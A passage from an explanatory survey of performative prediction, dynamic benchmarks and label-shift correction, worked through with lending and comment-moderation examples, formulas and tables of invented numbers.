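If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. In another, the loss has no curvature, so the best prediction is always at one end of the allowed range, and retraining can jump between the ends even if the data depend only weakly on the model.

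The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so retraining can converge even when its conditions are not met. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a version that takes one small step per round instead of retraining fully. It converged when the reaction was weak, although none of their settings met the corresponding theorem's condition. Neural networks need a different treatment because their loss is generally not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models the data as depending on a network's predictions rather than its parameters, so two networks with different parameters but identical predictions produce the same data.

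### Stable models can be the worst ones

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how much the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. For the lender, L is 1, so the bound is 0.4, and the actual gap is 0.33. Both are fairly large, since predictions can only range from 0 to 1.

If the default rate reacts slightly more strongly to the prediction, at 0.2 + 0.6θ, retraining still converges, this time to 0.5. But the expected loss is now 0.2 + 0.2θ − 0.2θ², which is highest at 0.5, so the lender ends up with the worst possible prediction even though half of the borrowers default, as predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also questions whether predictions are valuable just because they match the outcomes they help to cause.

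Choosing the optimal model would not necessarily help the borrowers. In this second example, predictions of 0 and 1 tie for the lowest loss, at 0.2, but predicting 0 leads to a default rate of 20% and predicting 1 leads to a default rate of 80%. Performative risk is lower when outcomes are easier to predict, whether they are good or bad, so a lender that cares about defaults or profit has to include them in the loss.

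*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) identifies conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. In the lending example, the squared loss meets these conditions only if the strength of the reaction is below 0.5, whereas retraining converges for any strength below 1.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, used successive deployments to estimate how the data react to the model, then used that estimate to search for the optimum. The lender could do this after two rounds. Raising the prediction from 0.2 to 0.28 raised the default rate from 28% to 31.2%, or 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of prediction. At the stable point, the slope of the loss on current data is zero, so ordinary retraining stops. Including the prediction's effect on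 defaults adds 0.4 × (1 − 2θ), or 0.133, so the full slope is positive and the lender should lower its prediction. The method assumes that the developer knows the general form of the distribution, such as a bell curve whose average depends on the model.

### The same applicant, a different outcome

The lender's applicants don't change between rounds, but they default at different rates. P(x) is fixed and P(y|x) moves, which makes this a concept shift. Because the deployed model causes it, it is a performative concept shift. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, express the dependence as

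P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, ŷ) P(ŷ|x), summed over the possible predictions ŷ

The first factor describes how a person with features x responds to a prediction ŷ, and the second is the model. Replacing the model changes P(y|x) even though people still respond to a given prediction in the same way.

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that a fair model can also become unfair when its predictions change outcomes. In their invented example, 30% of low-income applicants would become homeowners without a loan and 81% with one. If lenders approve 30% of these applicants, about 45% become homeowners, so a model that predicts the more likely outcome predicts that none will. It is correct for about 55% of both women and men. Suppose loan officers then use the predictions to find people who need help, and raise the approval rate to 90% for one sex only. About 76% of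 that group become homeowners, and the model's accuracy for them falls to 24%. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend predicting what would happen under a specified decision. For the lender, this means estimating the risk of default at each interest rate and choosing the rate separately.

Retraining can be dangerous when acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted and give them extra follow-up care. If the care works, a retrained model may learn that such patients are at low risk, and the hospital may then withhold the care that prevented their readmission.

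Applicants can also react by changing what the bank records about them. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with the credit records of 18,357 people. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by adjusting three features, such as their number of open credit lines, but their recorded default outcomes did not change. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the adjustments were small and failed to converge when they were large.

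Fybish and Susnjak class this kind of reaction as covariate shift, since researchers usually assume that P(y|x) stays the same. That assumption holds if x means a person's real circumstances, but it may not hold if x means what the bank has on file. Suppose 100 applicants have high card balances and 40 of them default, while 100 have low balances and 10 default. If 50 of the first group pay down their cards just before applying and still default at a 40% rate, the bank has 150 low-balance applicants with 30 defaults. The default rate for low balances rises from 10% to 20%, although nobody repays any differently.

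The total number of defaults distinguishes the two cases. It is still 50 among the same 200 people, whereas a higher interest rate would have raised it. A real lender would find this comparison harder, partly because it sees repayment only on the loans it grants, a problem that a later section covers.

### Reactions that take time

So far the default rate has depended only on the current model. In reality, borrowers may still be paying off loans from an earlier one, and news of a change in policy takes time to spread. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore studied the stateful version, in which the previous data matter too:

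dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here dₜ is the distribution in round t and Tr is a fixed rule, the transition map. Suppose half of the lender's default rate carries over from the previous round and half responds to the current prediction. If the lender retrains every round, the default rate rises from 20% to 24%, then 26.8%, then 28.8%. It still approaches 1/3, but each round closes only 30% of the remaining gap instead of 60%.

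A stable point is now a model paired with a distribution, where the model is the best fit to the distribution and the distribution stays the same while the model is in use. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges to such a pair if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now limits the effect of the old data as well as that of the model. For squared loss, this means that ε must be below 0.5 rather than 1. Their example shows that the stricter limit is necessary. In it, the outcome in each round is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the model's prediction. Since the retrained model predicts exactly d, the two effects add up, and the distance between successive models is multiplied by 2ε each round, which means it grows by 20% a round when ε is 0.6.

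Brown and colleagues also simulated three groups of loan applicants who learned of changes at different speeds. The fastest group responded to the current model, the second to the previous model and the slowest to the model before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more predictions of repayment than the slowest. Waiting three rounds between retrainings, so that everyone could catch up, reduced the gap only to 2.09%. Waiting required fewer retrainings but took longer overall. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far, as a music platform's listening data might.

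### Predicting from predictions

A lender that knew how its predictions affected repayment could estimate how a new model would perform before using it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose learning this effect by training a second model to predict repayment from both the applicant's features and the prediction the applicant received, a method they call predicting from predictions. It works only if the lender stored its old predictions.

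Storing the predictions is not always enough to identify their effect on outcomes. Suppose applicants have different base risks x, the true default rate is x + 0.4ŷ, and the deployed model predicted ŷ = x. The records then fit x + 0.4ŷ and 1.4x equally well, although the prediction has no effect in the second formula. If the lender now halves its predictions, an applicant with x = 0.2 will default with probability 0.24, but the second formula still gives 0.28. We can't tell from the old data which formula is right, because applicants with the same features always received the same prediction.

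Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that any of three conditions can resolve this:

- **Random variation in the predictions.** If similar applicants receive different predictions by chance, the lender can compare what happens to them. But this would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation of lenders currently rules out.
- **A deployed model that is more complex than the real relationship.** If default risk rises in a straight line with x but the model's predictions follow a curve, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
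- **Predictions with only a few possible values.** If the model simply labels people as safe or risky, the lender can compare applicants just above and just below the threshold. They are nearly alike but received different labels.

The last two conditions assume that the effects of features and predictions add up. If risky applicants respond more strongly to a high interest rate than safe ones, a comparison at the threshold measures only the effect near it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise updating models gradually.

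A test of the approach used census records and simulated the effect of the predictions. When at least one of the conditions held, the model that used past predictions stayed accurate after the deployed model changed. The error of a model that did not use them grew as the simulated effect became stronger. When none of the conditions held, adding past predictions made performance worse.

A developer who already knows how predictions change outcomes may not need any data from after deployment. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, studied cases where a yes-or-no prediction changes the chance of the outcome by a known linear rule. Suppose a warning of default raises the chance from p to p + 0.25(1 − p). An applicant with a 20% risk has a 40% risk if the bank issues the warning. The developer can apply this rule to the original records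 to estimate each candidate model's performative risk, but the size of the effect, 0.25 in this example, is difficult to find.

### Detecting whether a model changes its data

All these methods presuppose that predictions affect the data. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed a test for whether they do, called CheckerBoard, for data that arrive as a continuous stream:

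1. Divide the range of one feature into bands, and predict 0 and 1 in alternate bands, whatever the real model would have predicted.
2. After a fixed number of cases, usually 1,000 in their experiments, swap the predictions.
3. Within each period, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100, to see whether the mix of cases changed.
4. Test whether the changes differ between correct and incorrect predictions.

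The swapping makes this an experiment, because a change unrelated to the predictions, such as a recession, should not reverse whenever the predictions do. Standard drift detectors don't distinguish changes caused by predictions from other changes. ADWIN, one of the detectors that Gower-Winter and colleagues tried, detected all but the weakest simulated effects when paired with a suitable classifier, but it could not have identified predictions as their cause.

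CheckerBoard detected strong effects in nearly every run. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs where predictions had no effect, compared with the roughly 1% expected from a statistical test set at the 1% level. It did well on loan and water quality records, but failed on credit card transactions, of which only 0.17% were fraudulent.

The test would also be hard to use in lending, because the bank would have to deliberately give some applicants wrong predictions. The simulations changed how often each kind of case arrived but kept its label the same, so they don't show whether the test would detect the lender's problem, where the same applicants keep arriving but more of them default.

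### Real effects and simulated reactions

There is evidence that predictions can change outcomes, much of it from outside machine learning. In their survey of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research in which expectations about a patient's survival influenced decisions about resuscitation, and thereby survival itself. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite research on how price estimates from the property website Zillow affect sale prices, and on pupils who do better when their teachers expect more of them.

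The evidence on how to handle such effects is much more artificial. The experiments by Perdomo, Brown, Mendler-Dünner, Kirev, Gower-Winter and their colleagues all used real records at some point, but the researchers wrote the rule by which people or data reacted. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected performative drift. Brown and colleagues add that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone determine how sensitive it is, and they read their own theorems as conditional statements.

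Interest rates are the standard example in this literature, but the credit simulations by Perdomo and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues left out the effect of rates on default. In those simulations, applicants changed their features but repaid as before. Kirev and colleagues simulated changing outcomes on credit records, but chose the effects themselves. Learning whether a real lender's reaction is closer to 0.04 or 0.4 would require comparing similar borrowers who were charged different rates.

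## A mathematical theory of dynamic benchmarks

A dynamic benchmark, unlike a lender's model, changes only the examples that later models are trained and tested on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner still count it as a special case of performative prediction, one that tries to use the feedback between models and data well. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022, published 2023), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt asked whether models are bound to keep improving as the rounds go on. They described the work as the first theory of the subject.

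Let D be the distribution of all the comments that matter to the website, and D₀ the distribution of an ordinary dataset, which may contain too few of some kinds. Assume for now that some model in the available family labels everything in D correctly. Each round has three steps:

1. Developers fit a model hₜ to the current data Dₜ. Its error on Dₜ is at most ε above the lowest possible error.
2. Annotators return the distribution of the model's errors, meaning all the comments in D that it gets wrong, in their natural proportions.
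3. The organisers mix D₀ with the errors from every round so far to make the next dataset, Dₜ₊₁.

The final classifier is a majority vote among all the models, and success is measured by its error on D. The theory leaves out sampling and treats every dataset as unlimited. The aim is an error far below ε, because even a classifier that is 95% accurate on D can do badly if most of the comments it is used on in practice come from the 5% it gets wrong.

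### Three perfect fits

If ε is 0, three rounds are enough. The first model is wrong only on comments outside D₀. Annotators add those, and the second model gets them right. The third is right on every comment that either of the first two got wrong. At most one of the three models is wrong on any comment, so the majority vote is always correct.

A single model has no such guarantee. Shirali and colleagues proved only that, with perfect fits, at most 1/α models in the whole sequence can have an error above α. For α = 0.1, this means up to ten models could be wrong more than 10% of the time.

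### Three imperfect fits

Now suppose ε is above 0 and D₀ is the same as D. The first model errs on at most ε of the comments. The second trains on an equal mixture of D₀ and the first model's errors. Its average error over the two halves is at most ε, so its error on either half is at most 2ε. Likewise, the third model's error on each of the three parts of its data is at most 3ε.

The vote fails only where at least two models fail together. Multiplying one model's error rate by the chance that a later model repeats the error gives, for the three pairs,

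error of the vote ≤ (ε × 2ε) + (ε × 3ε) + (2ε × 3ε) = 11ε²

When ε is 1%, this is 0.11%. When ε is 10%, it is 11%, which is worse than the first model alone. But the bound is loose, because it allows for a model having the highest possible error on every part of its data at once. The second model's two error rates add up to at most 2ε, and the third model's three to at most 3ε. Taking this into account lowers the bound to 6ε², or 6% when ε is 10%.

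If D₀ differs from D, the original bound grows by 8εd, where d is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often any two models disagree. With ε at 1% and d at 10 percentage points, the bound rises from 0.11% to 0.91%. The error is therefore of order ε² only if the ordinary dataset was already close to the target.

The guarantee also applies only to the vote, and the theory allows the second model on its own to make twice as many errors as the first. Nie and colleagues trained a single new model on all the data collected so far instead of taking a vote.

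### How progress stalls

Shirali and colleagues also proved that further rounds may not help much. For any number of rounds (three or more), any mixing proportions and any voting weights, there is a case in which the vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of D. If ε is 10%, that is 0.125%, or one comment in 800.

Their construction is easiest to follow with 800 equally common comments. One of them is a blind spot that every model gets wrong.

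- The first model gets 20 comments wrong, the blind spot and 19 others. That is 2.5% of D. Annotators return all 20, so the blind spot makes up only 5% of the errors they add.
- The second model learns the 19 others but misses the blind spot again, along with 19 new comments. Its error on its training data is halfway between 2.5% and 5%, well within the permitted 10%.
- The next 18 models do the same, each with 19 new errors.
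- By the 21st model, each earlier batch of errors makes up about 1/21 of the data. This model can repeat all of the first model's mistakes and still have an error of only 9.4% on its training data. Later models can go on reusing old mistakes forever.

Every model gets the blind spot wrong, so no vote among them can correct it. The blind spot arises because each batch of errors becomes a smaller share of the data as rounds are added, while the permitted error stays at 10%. A model can eventually misclassify a whole batch that earlier models had learned and still stay within that limit. The construction doesn't depend on very flexible models, because a similar one exists for models that only pick out two ranges of a single number.

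Shirali and colleagues conclude that rounds beyond the third have no provable benefit, but this conclusion concerns the order of the error. When ε is 10%, the guarantee after three rounds is an error of 6% and the worst case for a longer process is 0.125%, so later rounds could still help a great deal without contradicting either result. The gains that Wallace and colleagues measured over 20 rounds are therefore compatible with the theory.

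### When the errors are mostly noise

So far every comment has had a correct label that a model could learn. Suppose instead that 4% of comments are so ambiguous that their labels are coin flips, and that ε is 1%. Among 10,000 comments, 400 have random labels, and any model will mispredict about 200 of those. If it also gets 100 of the other comments wrong, annotators will return 300 errors, two-thirds of them noise. In an equal mixture of these errors and the original data, 35% of comments have random labels (half of 4% plus half of 67%).

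A better model makes the proportion worse. If it gets only 20 of the other comments wrong, 91% of the collected errors are noise.

Shirali and colleagues proved that if the share of random labels, δ, is larger than ε, randomly labeled comments take up a substantial part of the data. The guarantee lasts for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. After that, the assumptions allow models to make enough real mistakes to dilute the noise. A model trained on such noisy data may do unexpectedly badly on comments with clear labels.

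Checking the labels removes only some of the noisy errors. Under the rule used for Adversarial NLI, two people check each error and a third breaks ties. If their answers on the noisy examples are also coin flips, half of the noisy errors will pass. In the example, that leaves 100 noisy errors and 100 real ones. Requiring both checkers to agree with the original label would still let through 50 noisy errors, a third of the total.

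Coin flips are a simplification, however. Phang and colleagues, whose filtering also favoured examples with low agreement, cite research showing that annotators often disagree because they interpret a sentence differently. If 80% of annotators choose one label, a model can learn to predict that label, and only the other 20% of labels will count as errors.

### A second layer

Since the vote of three models has an error of order ε², Shirali and colleagues tried adding a second layer, in a design they call hierarchical:

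1. Run three rounds as before and take the vote, g₀.
2. Collect the errors of g₀, mix them with D₀, and run three more rounds from that starting point. Call the new vote g₁.
3. Add the errors of g₁ to the mixture and run three more rounds to get g₂.
4. Take a final vote among g₀, g₁ and g₂.

The second layer reduces the error to order ε³, rather than the ε⁴ that squaring it again would give. The first vote is wrong on a fraction of comments of order ε². The training data for g₁ includes these comments, but each of the three models behind g₁ can still misclassify a fraction of order ε of them, and in the worst case they misclassify the same ones. Both votes are then wrong on a fraction of comments of order ε² × ε = ε³.

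These are the bounds in the paper when D₀ and D are the same:

| Bound on the final vote's error | Formula | ε = 10% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, three rounds: at most | 11ε² | 11% | 0.11% |
| One layer, worst case for any number of rounds: at least | ε²/8 | 0.125% | 0.00125% |
| Two layers: at most | 543ε³ | 54% | 0.054% |
| Two layers, worst case: at least | ε³/2 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

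When ε is 10%, the guarantee for two layers is useless. It falls below the one-layer worst case only when ε is less than about 0.023%. Two layers may well help at ordinary error rates, but the theorems don't establish that.

By the paper's count, the design takes nine rounds of annotation instead of three, and adding a third layer would bring the total to 27. Teams can't save time by running the parts separately, because their annotators might find the same weaknesses. Shirali and colleagues knew of no dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20 rounds.

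They also considered improving the model directly through boosting, a standard way to combine weak classifiers. Boosting gives each comment a weight that depends on how badly the combined model currently handles it. A blind spot that every model misses gains weight until a new model has to learn it. After t rounds the error is at most

exp(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2)

With ε at 10%, this falls below 0.125% at the 21st round and keeps falling. But the organisers would have to compute weights over every possible comment and draw new samples from D, which may be impossible.

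### Simulated benchmarks

A worst case may be rare, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the one-layer process on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network and kept only the examples it labelled correctly, so that a network of the same design could, in principle, label all the remaining examples correctly.

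After each round, a program rather than annotators gave more weight to the examples that the latest network had got wrong. Shirali and colleagues repeated this process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, each time for at least 20 rounds. The runs differed only in the networks' random initialization and other randomness in training.

On both datasets, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, the spread between runs also changed little from round to round, which Shirali and colleagues took to mean that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad. Their own correlations don't fit this interpretation well. The vote's error at round 4 on CIFAR-10 barely predicted its error at round 25 (correlation 0.18, which could be chance).

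Another measure predicted the final error better. For each pair of networks, the researchers took the examples that both got wrong and calculated what share of them the vote also got wrong. In the blind-spot construction, this share is 100% for the first 2/ε rounds. Its correlation with the final error was 0.46 for the share at round 4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 for the share at round 6 on SNLI. This suggests that something like the blind spot arises in ordinary training, although the measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in final error between runs on CIFAR-10 and just under half on SNLI.

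The simulations used weak networks. The original ones had labelled only 73% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 68% of the SNLI training pairs correctly. The simulations also scored networks on the same examples they had trained on, and included no newly written examples. The results are good evidence that reweighting a fixed dataset can stall with small networks, but much weaker evidence about people writing new examples for a large language model.

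### Imperfect annotators and moving targets

Real annotators don't find all of a model's errors in their natural proportions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that annotators may concentrate on a few of a model's properties and overemphasize rare events. Shirali and colleagues argue that assuming ideal annotators strengthens their negative results, because progress can stall even under that assumption.

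This is convincing for writers who overlook errors, but returning errors in their natural proportions isn't always most useful. In the example with 800 comments, suppose an annotator notices that the blind-spot comment fooled both of the first two models and submits only that comment. It would then make up a third of the next dataset, and a model allowed 10% error would have to learn it. Testing each new example on all the earlier models, as well as the latest, could find such comments with little extra work.

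The theory also keeps the target distribution D fixed. If users change how they write to get around a filter, a low error on last year's comments guarantees little. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) uses "dynamic" for tests that transform their items over time so that models can't benefit from having seen them in training. These tests can also fall outside the theory, because their changes need not depend on any model's errors.

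### Learning from random counterexamples

Researchers have made more progress on worst cases in a related theory. In 1988, Angluin described a learner that proposes a classifier to a teacher, who either accepts it or returns one example it misclassifies. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 comments is abusive, and that every available classifier flags exactly one comment. A wrong classifier makes two errors, because it flags a harmless comment and misses the abusive one. If the teacher always returns the harmless comment, the learner can need 999 counterexamples. Picking between the two errors at random reveals the abusive comment half the time, so the learner then needs only about two counterexamples on average.

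*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) gives an algorithm that finds the right classifier among N candidates in at most log₄⸝₃ N rounds on average, or about 48 for a million candidates. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) studies random counterexamples using the Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the length of the longest series of examples, each chosen based on the labels so far, for which every possible sequence of labels fits some candidate. With two labels and a million candidates, it is at most 19.

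*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to a much broader class of teachers. The teacher may use any rule that would pick the same example if the learner's classifier and the correct one were swapped. Such rules include picking at random and picking the simplest example on which the two classifiers disagree. The average number of rounds is then at most proportional to the Littlestone dimension, and for some of these teachers no learner can do better. The paper also covers users who flag an answer as wrong without supplying the right one. The bound on the number of rounds is then larger by a factor of order k log k, where k is the number of possible labels.

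These learners reach the exact answer, whereas the process that Shirali and colleagues studied can stall. One difference is that Braverman and colleagues can design a learner that chooses each proposal strategically, while Shirali and colleagues allow any model that fits the current mixture to within ε. Random selection of errors can't fully explain the different outcomes, because the annotators in Shirali and colleagues' process also return errors in their natural proportions.

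The stronger guarantee requires the right classifier to be on a finite list of candidates. This rules out random labels, and Braverman and colleagues show by example that the list can't be infinite. For a large neural network, keeping track of every remaining candidate would be as impractical as it was in early active learning.

### Better models and sound rankings

All these results measure success by how good the final classifier is. They don't show that a dynamic benchmark ranks models fairly, and the experiments by Phang and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does.

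Label noise also matters differently for rankings. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for a benchmark is to collect just one noisy label per example. If 4% of labels are random, they make up about 4% of a randomly sampled test and lower every model's score by a similar amount, but they could make up two-thirds of a test built only from one model's errors.

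*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) provides theory about scores rather than models, for a fixed test set that developers use repeatedly. It analyzes how large the set must be for the best score so far to remain accurate after k submissions, when the benchmark has several criteria and users can weight them as they like. With enough criteria, the required size grows in proportion to √k, so a hundred times as many submissions require a test set ten times as large. Simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks exploited this weakness, but the paper leaves open how often it affects ordinary development. The result applies to models that adapt to a fixed test, not to a test built from one model's errors and then used to rank others.

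## Predicting how class proportions will shift

Demirel and colleagues propose a way to predict the make-up of the next dataset in active learning, dynamic benchmarks and fairness-driven sampling, so that a team could prepare a model for it in advance. In each case, if a classifier recognises harmless comments more reliably than abusive ones, the next batch may contain more abusive comments.

Kehrenberg and colleagues rely on a short summary of the model, its accuracy on each class. They cite Izzo and colleagues, who argue for such summaries because they doubt that people would react to a model's exact parameters unless most of those people were data scientists.

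The method has four steps:

1. Measure the current model's accuracy on each class.
2. Give these accuracies to a small network, the adapter, which has learned from earlier rounds to predict the next class proportions.
3. For each new example, multiply the model's score for every class by the ratio of that class's predicted share to its old share.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and choose the class with the highest.

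The backbone, the large pretrained network that produces the scores, does not need to be redesigned. This is the main practical difference from the method of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, which adds past predictions to the model's inputs. Past predictions are easy to add as an extra column in a table of loan records, but a pretrained image network accepts only pixels as input.

The correction assumes label shift, meaning that each class's share changes but its mix of inputs stays the same. Demirel and colleagues think concept shift is rarer in images and language, a claim a later section examines.

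### From accuracies to proportions

To simulate adaptive collection, Demirel and colleagues needed a rule that turns accuracies into class proportions. If a_k is the model's accuracy on class k, they set

share of class k = exp(a_k/τ) / Σ exp(a_j/τ), summed over all classes j

The number τ controls the direction and strength of the shift. When τ is negative, classes with low accuracy grow, as they would if people collected more of the examples the model gets wrong. When τ is positive, these classes shrink.

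Suppose the comment site starts with equal numbers of harmless and abusive comments, and its classifier gets 90% of the harmless ones and 70% of the abusive ones right. Its overall accuracy is 80%. With τ = −0.1, the two exponentials are e⁻⁹ and e⁻⁷. Their ratio is e², or about 7.4, so the next batch is about 12% harmless and 88% abusive. The same classifier's overall accuracy on that batch is

0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.7 ≈ 0.72

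It has lost eight percentage points without getting worse at recognising either class. Other values of τ give these results:

| τ | Harmless share | Abusive share | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| −0.1 | 12% | 88% | 72% |
| −0.01 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 70% |

As τ approaches zero from below, the rule becomes the class version of always sampling from the worst-served group. Accuracy cannot fall below 70% here, however strong the shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) gives the general result that, under label shift, a classifier's overall accuracy is never lower than its accuracy on its worst class.

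With many classes, one weak class can become much larger than any other. If a model is right 80% of the time on 99 classes and 50% of the time on the hundredth, setting τ = −0.1 raises the weak class from 1% of the data to 17%, which lowers overall accuracy from about 80% to 75%.

This rule depends only on the differences between accuracies. A new classifier that scored 95% and 75% would produce the same 12% and 88% as the old one. The rule also doesn't use the current proportions, so it leaves out the old data that teams usually keep.

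### Deriving the correction

Write p_old and p_new for probabilities before and after the shift. Bayes' rule gives the chance of class y for an input x in each case:

p_old(y|x) = p(x|y) · p_old(y) / p_old(x)

p_new(y|x) = p(x|y) · p_new(y) / p_new(x)

Under label shift p(x|y) is the same in both lines. Dividing the second by the first removes it:

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × [p_new(y)/p_old(y)] × [p_old(x)/p_new(x)]

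The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the corrected scores are rescaled to add up to 1, leaving the old score multiplied by the ratio of the class's new proportion to its old one. Neural networks usually produce raw scores, called logits, and turn them into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. Multiplying a probability by a ratio is then the same as adding the ratio's logarithm to the logit, and Demirel and colleagues apply the correction in this form.

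In the example, harmless comments go from 50% to 12% and abusive ones from 50% to 88%, so the ratios are 0.24 and 1.76. If the classifier assigns a comment a 70% probability of being harmless and a 30% probability of being abusive, multiplying by the ratios gives 0.17 and 0.53, which rescale to 24% and 76%. The comment's predicted label changes from harmless to abusive.

To see what this does to accuracy, suppose the classifier gives only three different scores. The table shows 2,000 comments before and after the shift:

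| Score for abuse | Harmless, before | Abusive, before | Harmless, after | Abusive, after | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 30 | 64 | 53 | 45% |
| 30% | 630 | 270 | 150 | 476 | 76% |
| 87.5% | 100 | 700 | 24 | 1,233 | 98% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 238 | 1,762 | |

The correction changes the decision only for the middle row, where the classifier now labels 476 abusive comments correctly and 150 harmless ones incorrectly. Overall accuracy on the new batch rises from 72% to 89%.

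That result is less impressive given that calling every comment abusive would score 88%. Accuracy on harmless comments also falls from 90% to 27%. When the class proportions are right, the correction minimises total errors, but it does so by misclassifying much of the class that has become rare. Site operators who worry about hiding harmless comments would need to give those errors extra weight.

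The scores also have to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the comments with a score of 30% are abusive. Neural networks are often overconfident. If the classifier had given the borderline comment a 1% chance of being abusive instead of 30%, the corrected chance would be 7% rather than 76%, and the comment would still be classified as harmless.

### Predicting the shift or measuring it afterwards

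A team that already has the new comments can often estimate their proportions without labels. In the example, the classifier flags 70% of abusive comments and 10% of harmless ones. If π is the share of abuse in the new batch, the share it flags is

0.7π + 0.1(1 − π)

It flags 1,257 of the 2,000 new comments, or about 63%. Solving for π gives 88%, the right answer.

Another method, from Saerens and colleagues, uses the scores themselves. It starts from the old proportions and averages the scores over the new batch, which gives an estimate of 65% abuse. It then corrects every score for that estimate and averages again, which gives 73%. Repeating this step gives 78%, and further repeats move the estimate towards 88%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found that this method competes very strongly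 with newer ones once the network's scores are properly calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues propose a variant that needs a weaker form of calibration. The variant first counts the classes among the most confident predictions, then works through the remaining examples from most to least confident, correcting each prediction for the class proportions so far. It consistently beat the method of Saerens and colleagues on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects.

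These estimates are probably the simpler choice for correcting a model already in use, because nobody needs to know why the proportions changed. They work equally well if an election caused the shift. But they come too late to help a team decide which model to deploy. To make that decision, the team has to predict the shift, which requires having learned how accuracy affects collection.

The adapter can only learn this from rounds that differ. If every past classifier did 20 points better on harmless comments than on abusive ones, the batch after each one would have contained about 88% abuse. The adapter would have no evidence of what happens when the classifier does equally well on both. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) addresses this problem by working out which models to deploy to learn the distribution map efficiently. It assumes that a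 model influences which of a few actions people take, and that features and outcomes depend on the model only through those actions. Label shift has the same structure, with the class in place of the action.

### Two hundred simulated rounds

Demirel and colleagues tested the adapter on five datasets of images and text, running 200 rounds each at low, moderate and high shift. They compared the adapter with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on newly collected data. They also tested the same correction with the true next proportions instead of the adapter's predictions, which shows the most the adapter could achieve.

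The best-known results are for two image datasets with 100 classes each, and both are for the high shift:

| Dataset | Average gain with predicted proportions | Average gain with true proportions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 3.31 points | 9.4 points |
| ImageNet100 | 4.25 points | 6.88 points |

The adapter thus achieved about a third of the possible gain on CIFAR100 and just over 60% on ImageNet100. It fell short because it predicted the class proportions too inaccurately, not because of a badly chosen summary, since the simulation set the proportions from per-class accuracy and gave the adapter those same accuracies. One likely reason for the inaccuracy is that the adapter had to predict 100 proportions from 100 accuracies, and each round gave it only one example of how they relate.

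On TerraIncognita, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras, fine-tuning did better than the adapter when the shift was low or moderate. This makes sense if the proportions hardly move, because even a perfect correction would then help little, while further training can still teach the model to recognise the animals better.

### Choosing a model before deployment

The adapter can also estimate how a candidate model will do on the data it brings about. The team measures the candidate's accuracy on each class, predicts the next proportions and averages the accuracies using those proportions as weights. Here are three invented classifiers for the comment site, with equal classes before deployment and τ = −0.1 afterwards:

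| Classifier | Accuracy, harmless | Accuracy, abusive | Overall, before | Abusive share, after | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | **84%** | 94% | 72% |
| B | 88% | 76% | 82% | 77% | 79% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | **80%** |

The order reverses completely. Classifier A has the best average but the widest gap between classes, so the next batch concentrates on its weakness.

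Demirel and colleagues found such a reversal in a comparison of three models, where the one that ranked first before deployment ranked last afterwards. In a larger comparison of eight models, the first-ranked model fell only to third. The adapter's predicted ranking of the eight put two of them in the wrong order, but a team using it would still have had useful warning about the apparent winner.

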